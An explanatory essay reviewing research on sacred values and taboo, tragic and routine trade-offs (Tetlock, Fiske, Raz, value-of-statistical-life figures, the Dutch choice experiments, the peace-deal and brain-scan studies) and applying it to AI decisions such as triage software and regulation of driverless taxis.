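# How publics and institutions react when AI policy trades off sacred values

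## Sacred values and the three kinds of trade-off

A sacred value is a value that a community refuses to weigh against ordinary goods such as money or convenience. Human life is the most familiar example, and others include religious faith, the equal vote and the bond between parents and children. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied what happens when somebody weighs such a value anyway, drawing on older work in sociology, anthropology and moral philosophy. This matters for policy because people who run institutions often cannot avoid these trade-offs. A hospital director with a fixed budget, or a regulator who decides how safe a road must be, must weigh lives against money whether or not the public approves. Companies and governments now hand some of these decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), and the rules they write for AI raise the same conflicts.

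*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) gives the standard definition of a sacred value as one that a moral community treats "as possessing infinite or transcendental significance that precludes comparisons, trade-offs" and any other mixing with secular values. Such values need not be religious. The paper's examples include the fundamentalist's faith, the liberal's commitment to racial equality and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy. Tetlock and colleagues also caution that people's choices may contradict the infinite weight their community professes to give a value. For example, a father who calls his daughter's safety priceless may still buy the mid-priced car seat.

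Some psychologists prefer the term "protected value". Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's 1997 definition of it as a value that resists trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. That definition doesn't mention a community or infinite worth, but the two terms apply to nearly the same values.

A sacred value differs from a strong preference in that even asking someone to put a price on it gives offence. A collector who would hate to part with a painting has a strong preference, because they would still sell for a high enough offer and nobody would think worse of them for naming a price.

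Legal status does not determine what people hold sacred either. People often waive or sell legal rights, as when an injured customer drops a lawsuit in return for a settlement. In the early 1990s, Tetlock and colleagues questioned politically active American students. The libertarians, of whom there were only twelve, saw little wrong with selling organs or adoption rights, although both were illegal. Liberals took more offence than conservatives at paying doctors and lawyers, which was legal.

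Options can be hard to compare even when no sacred value is at stake. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly better legal career would then have to beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* treats this as a model case of a comparison that may have no answer, yet nobody feels ashamed of thinking it over. A sacred value can even make a choice easier. A parent who would never sell a child can refuse an offer without calculating anything, and still find it revolting. In two experiments reported in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner found that the difficulty of a decision and the bad feeling it caused followed different patterns.

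### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues classify trade-offs by what is on each side. The examples below all assume a community that holds life and family sacred.

| Trade-off | What people must weigh | Everyday example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | One ordinary good against another | A family spends its savings on a house | A clinic chooses between a cheap transcription program and a faster, dearer one |
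| Taboo | A sacred value against an ordinary good | A couple offers cash for the right to adopt an orphan | A driverless-taxi company omits a sensor that would prevent a few deaths, because of its price |
| Tragic | One sacred value against another | A woman can reach only one of her two dying parents in time | A hospital's software ranks two patients for the last intensive-care bed |

All three can be hard, but observers judge them differently: in Tetlock and colleagues' experiments, long deliberation made a decision-maker look better when the trade-off was tragic and worse when it was taboo. The sorting also depends on how somebody describes the case. If the taxi company can say that the money for the sensor went into brakes that save other passengers, a taboo trade-off starts to look like a tragic one. (The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt use "tragic choice" more broadly,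 for any allocation of a scarce good or burden that must violate some value a society holds basic.)

### Four ways of relating

The anthropologist Alan Fiske's work helps explain why people are allowed to buy a house but not an orphan. Fiske lived among the Moose people of Burkina Faso and kept seeing the same few patterns in their work, meals, marriages and rituals. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality* (1992), he proposed that people in every culture build most of their social life from four models.

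- Communal sharing: members of a group treat one another as equivalent and keep no tally, as close families do with food.
- Authority ranking: people stand in an order. Superiors command and enjoy privileges, and they often owe protection in return. Armies work this way.
- Equality matching: people keep things even, by taking turns, returning favours or giving each person one vote.
- Market pricing: people reduce unlike things to a single scale and attend to ratios, as with prices, wages and cost-benefit analysis.

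What someone owes for a meal depends on their relationship with whoever provides it. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, imagine a man who asks his mother for the check after Thanksgiving dinner. She would take it as an offensive joke, but if he left a restaurant without paying, the staff would call the manager. After dinner at a colleague's house, he would owe a return invitation. A guest at a state dinner with the president owes neither payment nor an invitation, but may go home feeling more loyal.

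Fiske matched each model to a type of measurement scale. Communal sharing only sorts people into categories, authority ranking puts them in order, equality matching lets them add and subtract, and market pricing lets them multiply and divide as well. Fiske and Tetlock illustrate the difference with a car pool in which four people take turns driving to work and a fifth asks to join. She owns a Mercedes, so she proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth. To accept, the others would have to agree that a ride in her car is worth 8/5 of a ride in theirs. People make similar judgements whenever they choose a car to buy, but the proposal grates because members of a car pool count turns without weighing how much each one is worth.

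Market pricing also has what mathematicians call the Archimedean property, which means that for any two goods, some quantity of the first is worth at least as much as the second. In Fiske's example, enough kola nuts are worth more than any horse. Calling a value infinite denies this property. If the child has infinite value, no amount of money is worth as much as the child.

Fiske's definition of market pricing includes calculations of efficiency and expected utility, even when no money is involved. By that definition, a program that ranks patients in a free hospital by expected years of life gained per hour of treatment uses market pricing.

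Fiske and Tetlock explain taboo by arguing that people take offence when somebody values a thing that belongs under one model in the terms of another. The degree of offence depends on how far apart the two models are and on the direction of the move. They suggest that people in most cultures rank communal sharing highest, followed by authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing, and that moving from the top to the bottom offends most. Most Americans think it wrong to offer an eye for a kidney, and worse to offer cash for one. Moves up the ranking bother people much less, which is why it is acceptable to buy a birthday present but crass to sell one.

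Tetlock and colleagues later argued more narrowly that a trade-off is taboo to the degree that it extends market pricing into a domain governed by one of the other three models. Selling a child breaches communal sharing, paying a substitute to do one's compulsory military service breaches authority ranking, and buying votes breaches equality matching.

Cultures differ in which model they apply to which situation. In nineteenth-century West Africa, a man could respectably discuss how many brass rods to give for a wife, but asking the price of a millet field would have sounded absurd. The Moose, startled by how much the French colonists bought and sold, told a story that French parents kept accounts and handed their grown children an itemised bill. New technology disrupts these arrangements, and Fiske and Tetlock expect people to argue about unfamiliar cases by analogy with familiar ones. Someone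 who compares triage software to a doctor will hold it to different rules than someone who compares it to an insurance clerk.

The evidence is stronger for the four models than for their ranking. For the models, Fiske could cite fieldwork and nineteen experimental studies with people from five cultures. The ranking rests mainly on pilot data and ethnographic examples, and Fiske and Tetlock call it a general tendency with exceptions, such as Melanesian societies that put equality above authority. The theory also risks being circular. If the only sign that communal sharing governs kidneys is that people object to selling them, the theory merely redescribes the objection. It explains the objection only if an observer can tell which model applies before anyone mentions a price, for instance by watching whether people keep count of what they give.

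### Pricing a friendship

Tetlock uses Raz's idea of constitutive incommensurability to explain why the refusal is so stubborn. Two values are incommensurable in this sense when entering them into one calculation damages one of them.

The usual example is friendship. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. A real friend refuses and resents the suggestion. Raz asks what belief could explain that response. Believing that the friendship is worth less than the money, or the same, would not explain it. Raz also rejects the belief that the friendship is worth more, because a person who thought so should be happy to buy friendships, and friends don't do that either. The remaining belief is that friendship and money cannot be compared. Raz concludes that holding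 this belief is part of being a friend, so a person who thinks friendship has a price is not capable of having friends. He accepts the odd consequence that someone who cares more for money than for friends makes no mistake, but cannot have friendships.

Raz also noticed that people leave their friends for better-paid jobs in distant cities, and nobody is indignant. As in the billionaire's offer, they gain money at the expense of a friendship, but the exchange is indirect. The same holds when lives are at stake. Many people who would not let a stranger die for any sum of money would still limit what is spent on rescuing a sailor from a sunken submarine. Workers who would refuse a lump sum to breathe a carcinogen accept higher wages for jobs that expose them to one. This may be the most useful part of Raz's account for policy, because it attributes much of the offence to the form of the exchange.

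Chang thinks the argument for incomparability fails. A good friend can surely judge that a friendship is worth more than one dollar. And if someone who had never considered the question read some philosophy and decided that friendship and money are comparable, it is hard to believe this would show that none of her past friendships were real. Chang instead proposes that a close friendship is "emphatically better" than a million dollars, meaning that it is better and that adding more millions would not change that. This explains why people refuse to trade friendship for money, while still allowing the two to be compared. It also allows a small amount of a higher good to be worth less than a large amount of a lower one. Chang's example is a stiff, dutiful acquaintance with the local butcher, which is a friendship of sorts but is not better than everything a million dollars can buy.

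Chang's objection is persuasive as a point about value, but it has less force against the psychology. Tetlock and colleagues need only show that people treat the comparison as a betrayal, whether or not the comparison is possible. Still, if Chang is right about how values work and people react accordingly, resistance should weaken when the sacred value is barely at stake and the ordinary good is large.

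### The value of a statistical life

Governments put dollar figures on deaths as a matter of routine, using a measure called the value of a statistical life. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains it with round numbers. Take 100,000 people, and suppose that a cleaner water supply would remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from each of them over the next year. The expected number of deaths falls by

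100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1.

Nobody knows whose death that would have been. Now suppose that each person would pay $100, on average, for the reduction. Together they would pay

100,000 × $100 = $10 million

to prevent one expected death, and this is the value of a statistical life in that group. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer: $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

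The $10 million figure describes what people pay for small changes in risk. It does not imply that anyone in the group would pay $10 million to escape certain death (few could), or would agree to die for that amount. Economists estimate the figure from ordinary behaviour, such as buying smoke detectors or taking dangerous jobs for extra pay.

Officials use the value of a statistical life to judge rules. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect in March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that rate, a road-safety rule that costs $100 million is worth its cost if it prevents ten deaths, a benefit of $142 million, but not if it prevents five, a benefit of $71 million.

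A household that buys a smoke detector makes a routine trade-off. When a hundred thousand such purchases are added up and the total is labeled with the word "life", the trade-off looks taboo. EPA officials worried about this, and in 2010 they proposed replacing the term "value of a statistical life" with "value of mortality risk reduction", because the old name made them sound like a mugger demanding "Your money or your life". They also wanted to state the figure per one-in-a-million change in risk, which would turn $10 million per statistical life into $10 per person. Neither change would affect the underlying data or theory.

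An agency still makes a trade-off when it declines to put a dollar value on one side of it. In January 2026, the EPA stopped assigning dollar values to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). A spokeswoman said the agency would still consider those benefits, but the costs to industry kept their dollar figures. In WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, the legal scholar Richard Revesz warned that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore.

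### Where AI meets sacred values

AI affects sacred values in three kinds of decisions. Decisions about lives determine who receives a scarce treatment, whom a weapon strikes, or how much a company must spend to prevent a death. Decisions about autonomy restrict what adults may do, read or refuse, in order to protect them or others. Decisions about human status determine whether a machine may take over something that many people think humans owe each other, such as sentencing a prisoner or sitting with the dying.

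## What the experiments on taboo trade-offs found

Fiske's models help explain which trade-offs a community treats as taboo. Tetlock and colleagues proposed the sacred-value-protection model to explain what people do when somebody makes such a trade-off anyway, and tested it in five experiments.

Psychologists had mostly compared people either to scientists, who want accurate beliefs, or to economists, who want the best available outcome. By both standards, refusing even to consider an option is a fault. Tetlock and colleagues also compare people to theologians, who protect certain values from contamination. For a theologian, a flat refusal is a virtue because it shows both the person refusing and everyone else which community that person belongs to.

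### Outrage, cleansing and mere contemplation

According to the model, people who learn that a decision-maker has considered a taboo trade-off respond with moral outrage, which combines a harsh judgement of the decision-maker's character, anger or contempt, and a wish to punish. They may also want to punish bystanders who let the decision-maker go unpunished.

The model's other main prediction is moral cleansing. People who have the forbidden thought, even if they reject it after a moment, should feel tainted and look for a way to reaffirm the value, for instance by volunteering for a cause that protects it. Tetlock and colleagues call this the "mere contemplation effect". It separates their model from most versions of cognitive dissonance theory, in which people feel a need to make amends only after acting against their beliefs.

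Both reactions should grow stronger the longer someone considers the trade-off. If comparing a child's life with money damages the value of life, a longer comparison damages it more. Observers should therefore think worse of a hospital director who agonised over the money than of one who dismissed it at once, even if both save the child. This is the model's most distinctive prediction, since people usually think well of those who decide carefully.

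### What people may buy and sell

For Experiment 1, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates between 1991 and 1994 from campus political groups, which ranged from the Libertarian Party to the Socialist Workers Party. They used questions about economic and social policy to select 90 students with consistent views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxists and 12 libertarians. These students considered five routine purchases, such as food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including organs, votes, the adoption rights to an orphan and a substitute to serve one's prison sentence. For each, they said how immoral it was, how angry it made them, whether the law should ban it and what they thought of anyone who would allow it.

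The researchers combined the answers into an index of outrage from 1 to 7. Taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and routine ones 2.68. The libertarians hardly reacted to the taboo list. In written comments, they instead directed their anger at "moral busy bodies" who invent injuries to third parties to justify new regulations. The Marxists disliked even the routine purchases more than the other groups did.

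To measure cleansing, the researchers asked how willing the students were to volunteer against a fictitious ballot proposition to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half the students answered before going through the taboo list and half afterwards. Average willingness among liberals was 4.35 before the list and 5.68 after it, and among conservatives 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference among libertarians, who averaged near 2.1, or Marxists, who averaged near 5.4.

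The students had only read and judged a list, so this looks like evidence for mere contemplation. But they may also have learned from the list that some people want to sell such things, which would make the idea seem a more serious threat. Tetlock and colleagues accept that their results fit this explanation too. Ticking a box to volunteer also takes little effort.

### The director, the boy and the million dollars

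Experiment 2 tested the prediction about time. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a major hospital, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver.

The eight versions covered every combination of three differences. In half of them, Robert faced a taboo trade-off between Johnny's transplant and the $1,000,000 it would cost, which the hospital could otherwise spend on things like better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the other half, he faced a tragic trade-off between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old, with only one liver available. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and needed much time and thought. Finally, he either saved Johnny or chose the alternative.

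On the same 1-to-7 scale, long deliberation raised average outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 when the alternative was money, but lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 when the alternative was another child. These figures average over Robert's final choice. The separate averages for all eight versions show where the reversal comes from.

| Trade-off | Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a long, difficult decision |
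| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo | Saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo | Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic | Saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic | Saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When Robert kept the money, deliberation made little difference to outrage (5.14 versus 5.71, not statistically significant). When he saved Johnny, deliberation more than doubled outrage, to 3.43. Most of deliberation's effect in the taboo trade-off therefore comes from the cases where he made the choice nearly everybody wanted. Because 3.43 is below the midpoint of the scale, participants were withholding the credit he would have earned by deciding at once more than they were condemning him. They viewed him about as favourably as a Robert who had agonised over the two boys, and more favourably than one who had chosen between the boys quickly.

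The wish to punish Robert, by dismissing him or ending a friendship with him, followed a similar pattern. When he kept the money, this score also rose with deliberation, from 3.35 after a quick decision to 4.13 after a long one, the highest of the eight scores.

Participants could also offer to help a campaign for organ donation. They were more willing to do so after a taboo trade-off (4.88) than after a tragic one (4.06), and most willing when Robert had thought about the money for a long time (5.33). Whether he then saved Johnny made little difference. After seeing the results, Tetlock and colleagues suggested that long deliberation made the decision seem close, and that people feared the next one would go the other way.

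In the experiment, Robert decided either quickly and confidently or slowly and with difficulty, so it is unclear whether participants objected to the time he spent or to his finding the choice hard. A committee that takes six months because its rules require it might not provoke the same reaction.

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, in *How quick decisions illuminate moral character*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve sacred values: observers treat the speed of a decision as a clue to someone's character. In their two experiments, people judged someone more favourably for making a moral decision quickly, and more harshly for making an immoral one quickly. That would explain why the slow Robert gets less credit for saving Johnny, because his hesitation makes his motives look mixed. But it has trouble explaining why participants wanted to punish Robert more when he hesitated before keeping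 the money, since hesitation should then count in his favour as a sign of scruples. That result is the best evidence that the sacred-value-protection model adds something, but it comes from a single comparison between groups of roughly 28 people.

### A price for breaking the taboo

Scales from 1 to 7 cannot measure how much people would give up to avoid a taboo trade-off. Economists get closer with discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options and researchers infer how much each feature matters to them. The standard model adds up the weighted features of each option into a single score, called utility, so a large enough saving can always make up for additional deaths. This is again the Archimedean property, which people who hold life sacred are supposed to reject.

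Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, keep the sum but subtract a penalty from any option that makes a taboo trade-off. Chorus and colleagues had devised this model in 2018 for transport decisions. For a choice between two health-insurance policies, A and B, the utility of A is

V(A) = β₁ × deaths + β₂ × premium + τ × T

Here "deaths" is the change in patient deaths, in thousands, and "premium" is the change in the monthly premium, in euros. The weights β₁ and β₂ are negative because people dislike both deaths and costs. T equals 1 if A means more deaths and a lower premium than B, and 0 otherwise. The penalty, τ, is negative if people are averse to this trade-off. It does not apply if A means fewer deaths and a higher premium than B.

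Suppose that policy A cuts the premium by €5 and leads to 5,000 more deaths, while policy B raises the premium by €15 and prevents 10,000 deaths. With the weights that Smeele and colleagues estimated from a survey of the Dutch public,

V(A) = (−0.0268 × 5) + (−0.0467 × −5) − 0.9458 = −0.846

V(B) = (−0.0268 × −10) + (−0.0467 × 15) = −0.433

The model turns the difference into a share of choices:

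share choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(V(B) − V(A))) = 1 / (1 + e^0.413) ≈ 40%

Without the penalty, V(A) would be 0.100 and 63% would choose A, the cheaper policy. In this example, the aversion reduces that majority to a minority.

The penalty lowers support for policy A as much as a premium increase of about €20 a month would (the penalty divided by the weight on the premium, 0.9458 ÷ 0.0467). More surprisingly, it lowers support as much as about 35,000 further deaths would (the penalty divided by the weight on deaths, 0.9458 ÷ 0.0268 ≈ 35, with deaths counted in thousands). The penalty is also the same whether the cheaper policy leads to five extra deaths or five thousand. Perhaps respondents cared far more about the kind of bargain than about its size, or perhaps they could not grasp numbers of deaths in the thousands.

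A penalty of €20 is far below the infinite value in Tetlock's definition. People who would refuse the cheaper policy at any price don't fit the model, and Smeele and colleagues acknowledge that a "willingness to pay" means little for such people.

### Two health policies in the Netherlands

The weights above come from 708 people who each made fourteen choices between insurance policies. The penalty was largest, at about €20 a month, when the deadlier policy cut the premium below its current level. It was about €9 when both policies raised the premium but the deadlier one raised it by less. People seem to have minded the trade-off less when they could tell themselves that they were already paying more to save lives.

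Leaving the penalty out distorts the other results. The estimated value of saving 1,000 lives was €1.98 a month per person in the standard model and €0.57 in the model with the penalty. If the second model is right, surveys of this kind can overstate how much people are willing to pay to save lives, because the analysis counts their dislike of a taboo trade-off as concern for the patients.

Respondents also varied widely around these averages. Smeele and colleagues statistically sorted them into three groups by their pattern of choices. People in the most averse group (31% of the sample) would pay about €38 a month to avoid the worse kind of taboo trade-off, compared with €17 in the largest group (52%) and €7 in the most cost-conscious group (17%). Like Tetlock's libertarians, the cost-conscious respondents saw little taboo in the trade-off.

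In the second experiment, 691 people answered questions about raising premiums to pay for restoring lower-quality donor organs so that surgeons could transplant them. The policies differed in the number of patients who died waiting, the quality of life after a transplant and the premium. On average, the penalty was indistinguishable from zero. It appeared in only one of four groups, an older one with 16% of the respondents, and was weak even there. Smeele and colleagues suggest that organ transplants raise moral concerns for everybody, so the taboo no longer stands out. A more mundane explanation is that both new policies raised premiums, and the insurance experiment had found the smaller penalty when that was the case.

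All these payments were hypothetical, and people may be generous with money they don't have to hand over. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do we say what we do?* with 651 respondents from the organ survey. Before choosing, some read a text explaining that people answer differently when the money isn't real and urging them to think about what else they could buy. Those who didn't read it would pay €3.72 a month to save 100 lives. Those who read it would pay €0.93 less, and those who also answered a question about it would pay €1.33 less. The average penalty for taboo trade-offs was no different from zero with or without the text.

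Religious respondents who had not seen the text would pay €6.69 more than non-religious ones to avoid a taboo trade-off, but the gap was less than €2 among those who had seen it. Some of the aversion people express in surveys may therefore shrink once they think about real costs. In the insurance experiment, however, the most averse group was less likely to be religious than the largest group, so the role of religion is puzzling.

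In the insurance study, Smeele and colleagues set a group's penalty to zero when it came out significantly positive, meaning that its members seemed to favour the taboo trade-off, because they held that such a result contradicts the theory. This is presumably why the cost-conscious group has no estimate for the smaller penalty. They call the study exploratory and did not register their analysis in advance. These are reasons for caution about who feels the penalty, though the finding of an average penalty does not depend on these groups.

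### How well the findings hold up

The original experiments are more than 25 years old. Experiment 1 used students from one country, most of them members of political groups, and Experiment 2 used a story a few sentences long. No participant in either experiment lost money, a job or a friend. Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated.

The nearest thing to one comes from *Moral character evaluation*, in which Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum gave 95 Americans on an online labour market a modified story about Robert and Johnny. The surgery now cost $3 million, which the hospital could instead spend on improvements that would save more lives later. Participants still rated Robert's character at 6.47 out of 8 if he paid for the surgery and only 3.97 if he refused. This supports the simplest finding of Experiment 2, that people think far worse of a director who lets the boy die,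 and shows that it can hold even when the money could save other lives. The study didn't test the effect of deliberation.

In another study, Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum varied whether circumstances forced the director to hurry or gave him time. They found that observers used such deadlines to guess what a decision-maker was thinking, even though a deadline set by someone else is no evidence of his character. They argue that people give credit for a good act only if they think the right reason had occurred to the person.

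Moral cleansing has somewhat broader support, because Tetlock and colleagues also found it outside trade-offs. In another experiment, 330 participants played insurance agents and set a price for insuring a home in a high-risk district. Some were then told that most people in the district were Black. Of the 52 liberals who were told this, 27 lowered their price, compared with 2 of the 48 conservatives. Liberals who were told also became more interested in events such as a rally for racial equality. The effect explained 21% of the variation in cleansing, against 7% or 8% in the trade-off experiments, perhaps because these participants had done something that troubled them rather than only read about it.

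The same liberals were also somewhat more willing to help look for a missing student, which has nothing to do with race. The sacred-value-protection model implies that people repair the particular value under threat. This broader willingness to help fits better with the psychologist Claude Steele's theory of self-affirmation, in which people repair their self-image and can do so through unrelated good deeds.

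Outrage seems to persist even when people have a little time to think. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (2023) reports a test with about 1,500 people. Some had to answer within 10 or 35 seconds, depending on the question, and others had to wait before answering. The two groups showed almost the same degree of moral repugnance. The delays were short, so people might still change their minds over weeks of public argument.

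There is good evidence that many people condemn an official who puts money before an identifiable life, and that the strength of this reaction varies greatly between groups. There is much weaker evidence on whether merely deliberating over such a choice offends people.

### A regulator who takes a long time

Suppose a transport regulator spends a year deciding whether to require an extra sensor in driverless taxis. The sensor would cost the industry $100 million and prevent five deaths. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, preventing five deaths is worth less than $100 million, so the regulator's economists advise against the rule.

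If the public thinks the regulator spent the year weighing lives against money, the model predicts the worst reaction when the regulator follows this advice. It predicts that people will be angry about the decision and, because it took so long, more eager to see somebody dismissed. If the regulator requires the sensor instead, the model predicts a milder reaction, but less credit for the agency than if it had acted in the first week. In both cases, it predicts that some people will support road-safety campaigns more. Juries may react similarly to companies that make such calculations.

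The prediction reverses if people think the choice is between saving some lives and saving others, as in the earlier example of the sensor and the brakes. A long inquiry should then make the regulator look conscientious. Officials therefore have a motive to describe the choice that way, even if that is inaccurate.

The prediction about the final decision deserves more confidence than the one about the year of deliberation. Robert was one man deciding about one dying boy, whereas the regulator is an agency, the five victims are not yet identified, and the law may require a long inquiry. A fair test would put an agency in Robert's place, leave the victims unidentified, and vary only how long the decision took.

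## How firm sacred values are when benefits, wording or payments change

Officials who reframe a taboo trade-off as a routine or tragic one hope that people will then accept it. Reframing should fail if people hold their sacred values as absolutely as they claim, because someone who gives a value infinite weight will stand by it whatever the costs and benefits. If this consequence insensitivity is common, better evidence and bigger payments will win over very few opponents of a policy. If people only say their values are absolute, much of the opposition is open to persuasion.

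Survey answers suggest that sacred values are firm. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reviews studies in which people who held forests sacred tended to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one, a pattern psychologists call quantity insensitivity. The same people thought they should not buy shares in a company that fells forests, even if the purchase would not affect any trees. They seem to be following a rule about what they may do, regardless of how much forest is lost.

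Still, it costs nothing to say such things in a survey. Better evidence for firmness comes from people with a great deal at stake.

### Money for land

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises in the deals, but some said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify them. This group, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers on the question of giving up land, and 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

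Each person read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. These are two of the six sets:

| Version | Deal for settlers | Deal for Palestinian students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| With a material benefit | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years |
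| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return | Israel also declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material benefit made people who merely disliked the compromise less angry and less inclined to support violent opposition, as an economist would expect. Absolutists became angrier and more inclined to support violent opposition when the benefit was added. Ginges and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that weighing a sacred value against benefits is more offensive the more obvious it is.

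An obvious explanation is that absolutists took the money as a bribe. That can't be all of it, because in one settler version the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war and terrorism, and absolutists reacted badly to that as well. (They may simply not have believed it.)

The symbolic concessions worked much better, although they gave the other side no material benefit. Israel already absorbed no refugees under the basic deal, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return changed nothing in practice. Among absolutist settlers, symbolic Palestinian concessions cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. Among absolutist students, Israeli concessions cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that a deal would succeed, so people seem to have cared about the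 gesture itself.

This is evidence that sacred values hold firm against money, but also that their weight is not infinite. An infinite loss would stay infinite even if the other side lost something too. Ginges and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They measured only a softening of extreme opposition, which falls some way short of consent.

The finding has held up in further work, mostly by the same researchers. Two of them wrote in The New York Times (2009) that they had surveyed nearly 4,000 Palestinians and Israelis between 2004 and 2008 using the same three kinds of offer. *Religion group threat and sacred values* lists six later papers that report a backfire, but members of the original team wrote at least four of them. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to hold a value absolutely. Absolutists may trust the other side less or follow politics more closely, and either difference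 could affect how they respond to an offer of money.

### Selling answers after a brain scan

The peace deals were hypothetical, but Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) used real money in *The price of your soul*. They recruited 43 adults and scanned the brains of 32 while they read statements ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". The participants then made 62 choices, each between a statement and its opposite.

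They learned only afterwards that they could sell their answers. For each answer, they could either refuse to sell or name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite. Two ten-sided dice then gave a number up to 100. If that number was higher than the asking price, the person sold the answer for that many dollars. The asking price determined whether a sale happened but not the amount paid, so nobody could gain by misstating the lowest price they would accept.

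On average, people offered to sell 59% of their answers, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. They mostly refused to sell answers about the sanctity of human life, especially the lives of children. When the scanned participants answered the same questions 6 to 14 months later, 96% of the answers they had refused to sell were unchanged.

Statements that a person later refused to sell produced more activity in two brain regions. One, the left temporoparietal junction, was also more active when participants made choices that they later attributed to right and wrong rather than costs and benefits. Earlier research had linked the other, in the left prefrontal cortex, to retrieving rules from memory. Statements that people were willing to sell produced more activity in parietal regions, which were also more active during cost-benefit choices. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve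 sacred values as rules rather than calculate their worth.

That is a reasonable reading of the scans, but it doesn't show that people would keep to the rule if offered a large sum. Participants were paid the average over all 62 items, so an answer offered at $1, which would bring in about $50 on the dice, added only roughly 80 cents to the final payment. People who declined to sign away their belief in God therefore gave up less than a dollar. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that each item was worth little, but reply that few people asked for prices near the $100 limit, so a higher limit would not have tempted many more. That may be right for limits of a few hundred dollars, but it is hard to extend to a sum that would pay off a mortgage.

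The participants also offered to sell answers more often than they had said they would accept money to change the corresponding behaviour. Some of this gap probably exists because a signature doesn't commit anyone to act. But if people refuse hypothetical money even slightly more often than real money, surveys will make sacred values look firmer than they are.

### Asking for an exception

Tetlock (2003) reviewed the research in *Thinking the unthinkable* and concluded that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody reframes it as routine or tragic. The paper called moral boundaries "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible". For example, Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues (2020), in *Omission and Compromise*, cite an experiment in which apparently absolute opposition to selling organs fell substantially when the researchers stressed how many lives it would save.

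Tetlock also tested whether people would still object to a market once their reasons for objecting no longer applied. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a post on the economics site Econlib, reports that about 90% of the people he surveyed opposed markets for organs and for the adoption of babies. They mainly objected that the rich would get the organs and babies, that desperate poor people would do the selling, and that other solutions might exist. When Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor received vouchers, that everyone had a generous guaranteed income and that every alternative had failed, about 60% still objected.

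At least a third of the opponents had given reasons that really mattered to them, but the reasons the majority gave explained only part of their opposition, or none of it. This is not necessarily irrational, because a person may well doubt that any government would deliver the vouchers and the income, and so still object to the market that would exist in practice.

Baron and Leshner suspected that many absolute values are overgeneralisations. People may agree that no benefit could justify felling an old forest, for example, because they don't stop to think of a benefit as large as a cure for malaria. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions and called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. Ninety per cent said this about a company dumping its trash in a local river, but only 64% about doctors taking dying patients' organs without consent. The students probably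 took "no matter how great the benefits" to mean "this is very wrong", since it is hard to believe that so many people give a clean river infinite weight.

The interviewer then asked the students to think of a benefit that would make each action acceptable. They could do this for about half of their absolute values, but changed their minds about only 10%. Another experiment, with 63 people and a comparison group, asked some participants to think of exceptions for half of the items. Their absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and hardly changed on the rest. People seem to need a specific counterexample to give up an absolute answer, and they usually keep the answer even when they have one.

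### Small risks

Baron and Leshner's best evidence concerns probability. If losing a species is infinitely bad, then a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it is also infinitely bad, because any fraction of infinity is infinite. Anyone who truly believes the loss is infinitely bad should therefore refuse to accept that risk in return for cheaper wheat.

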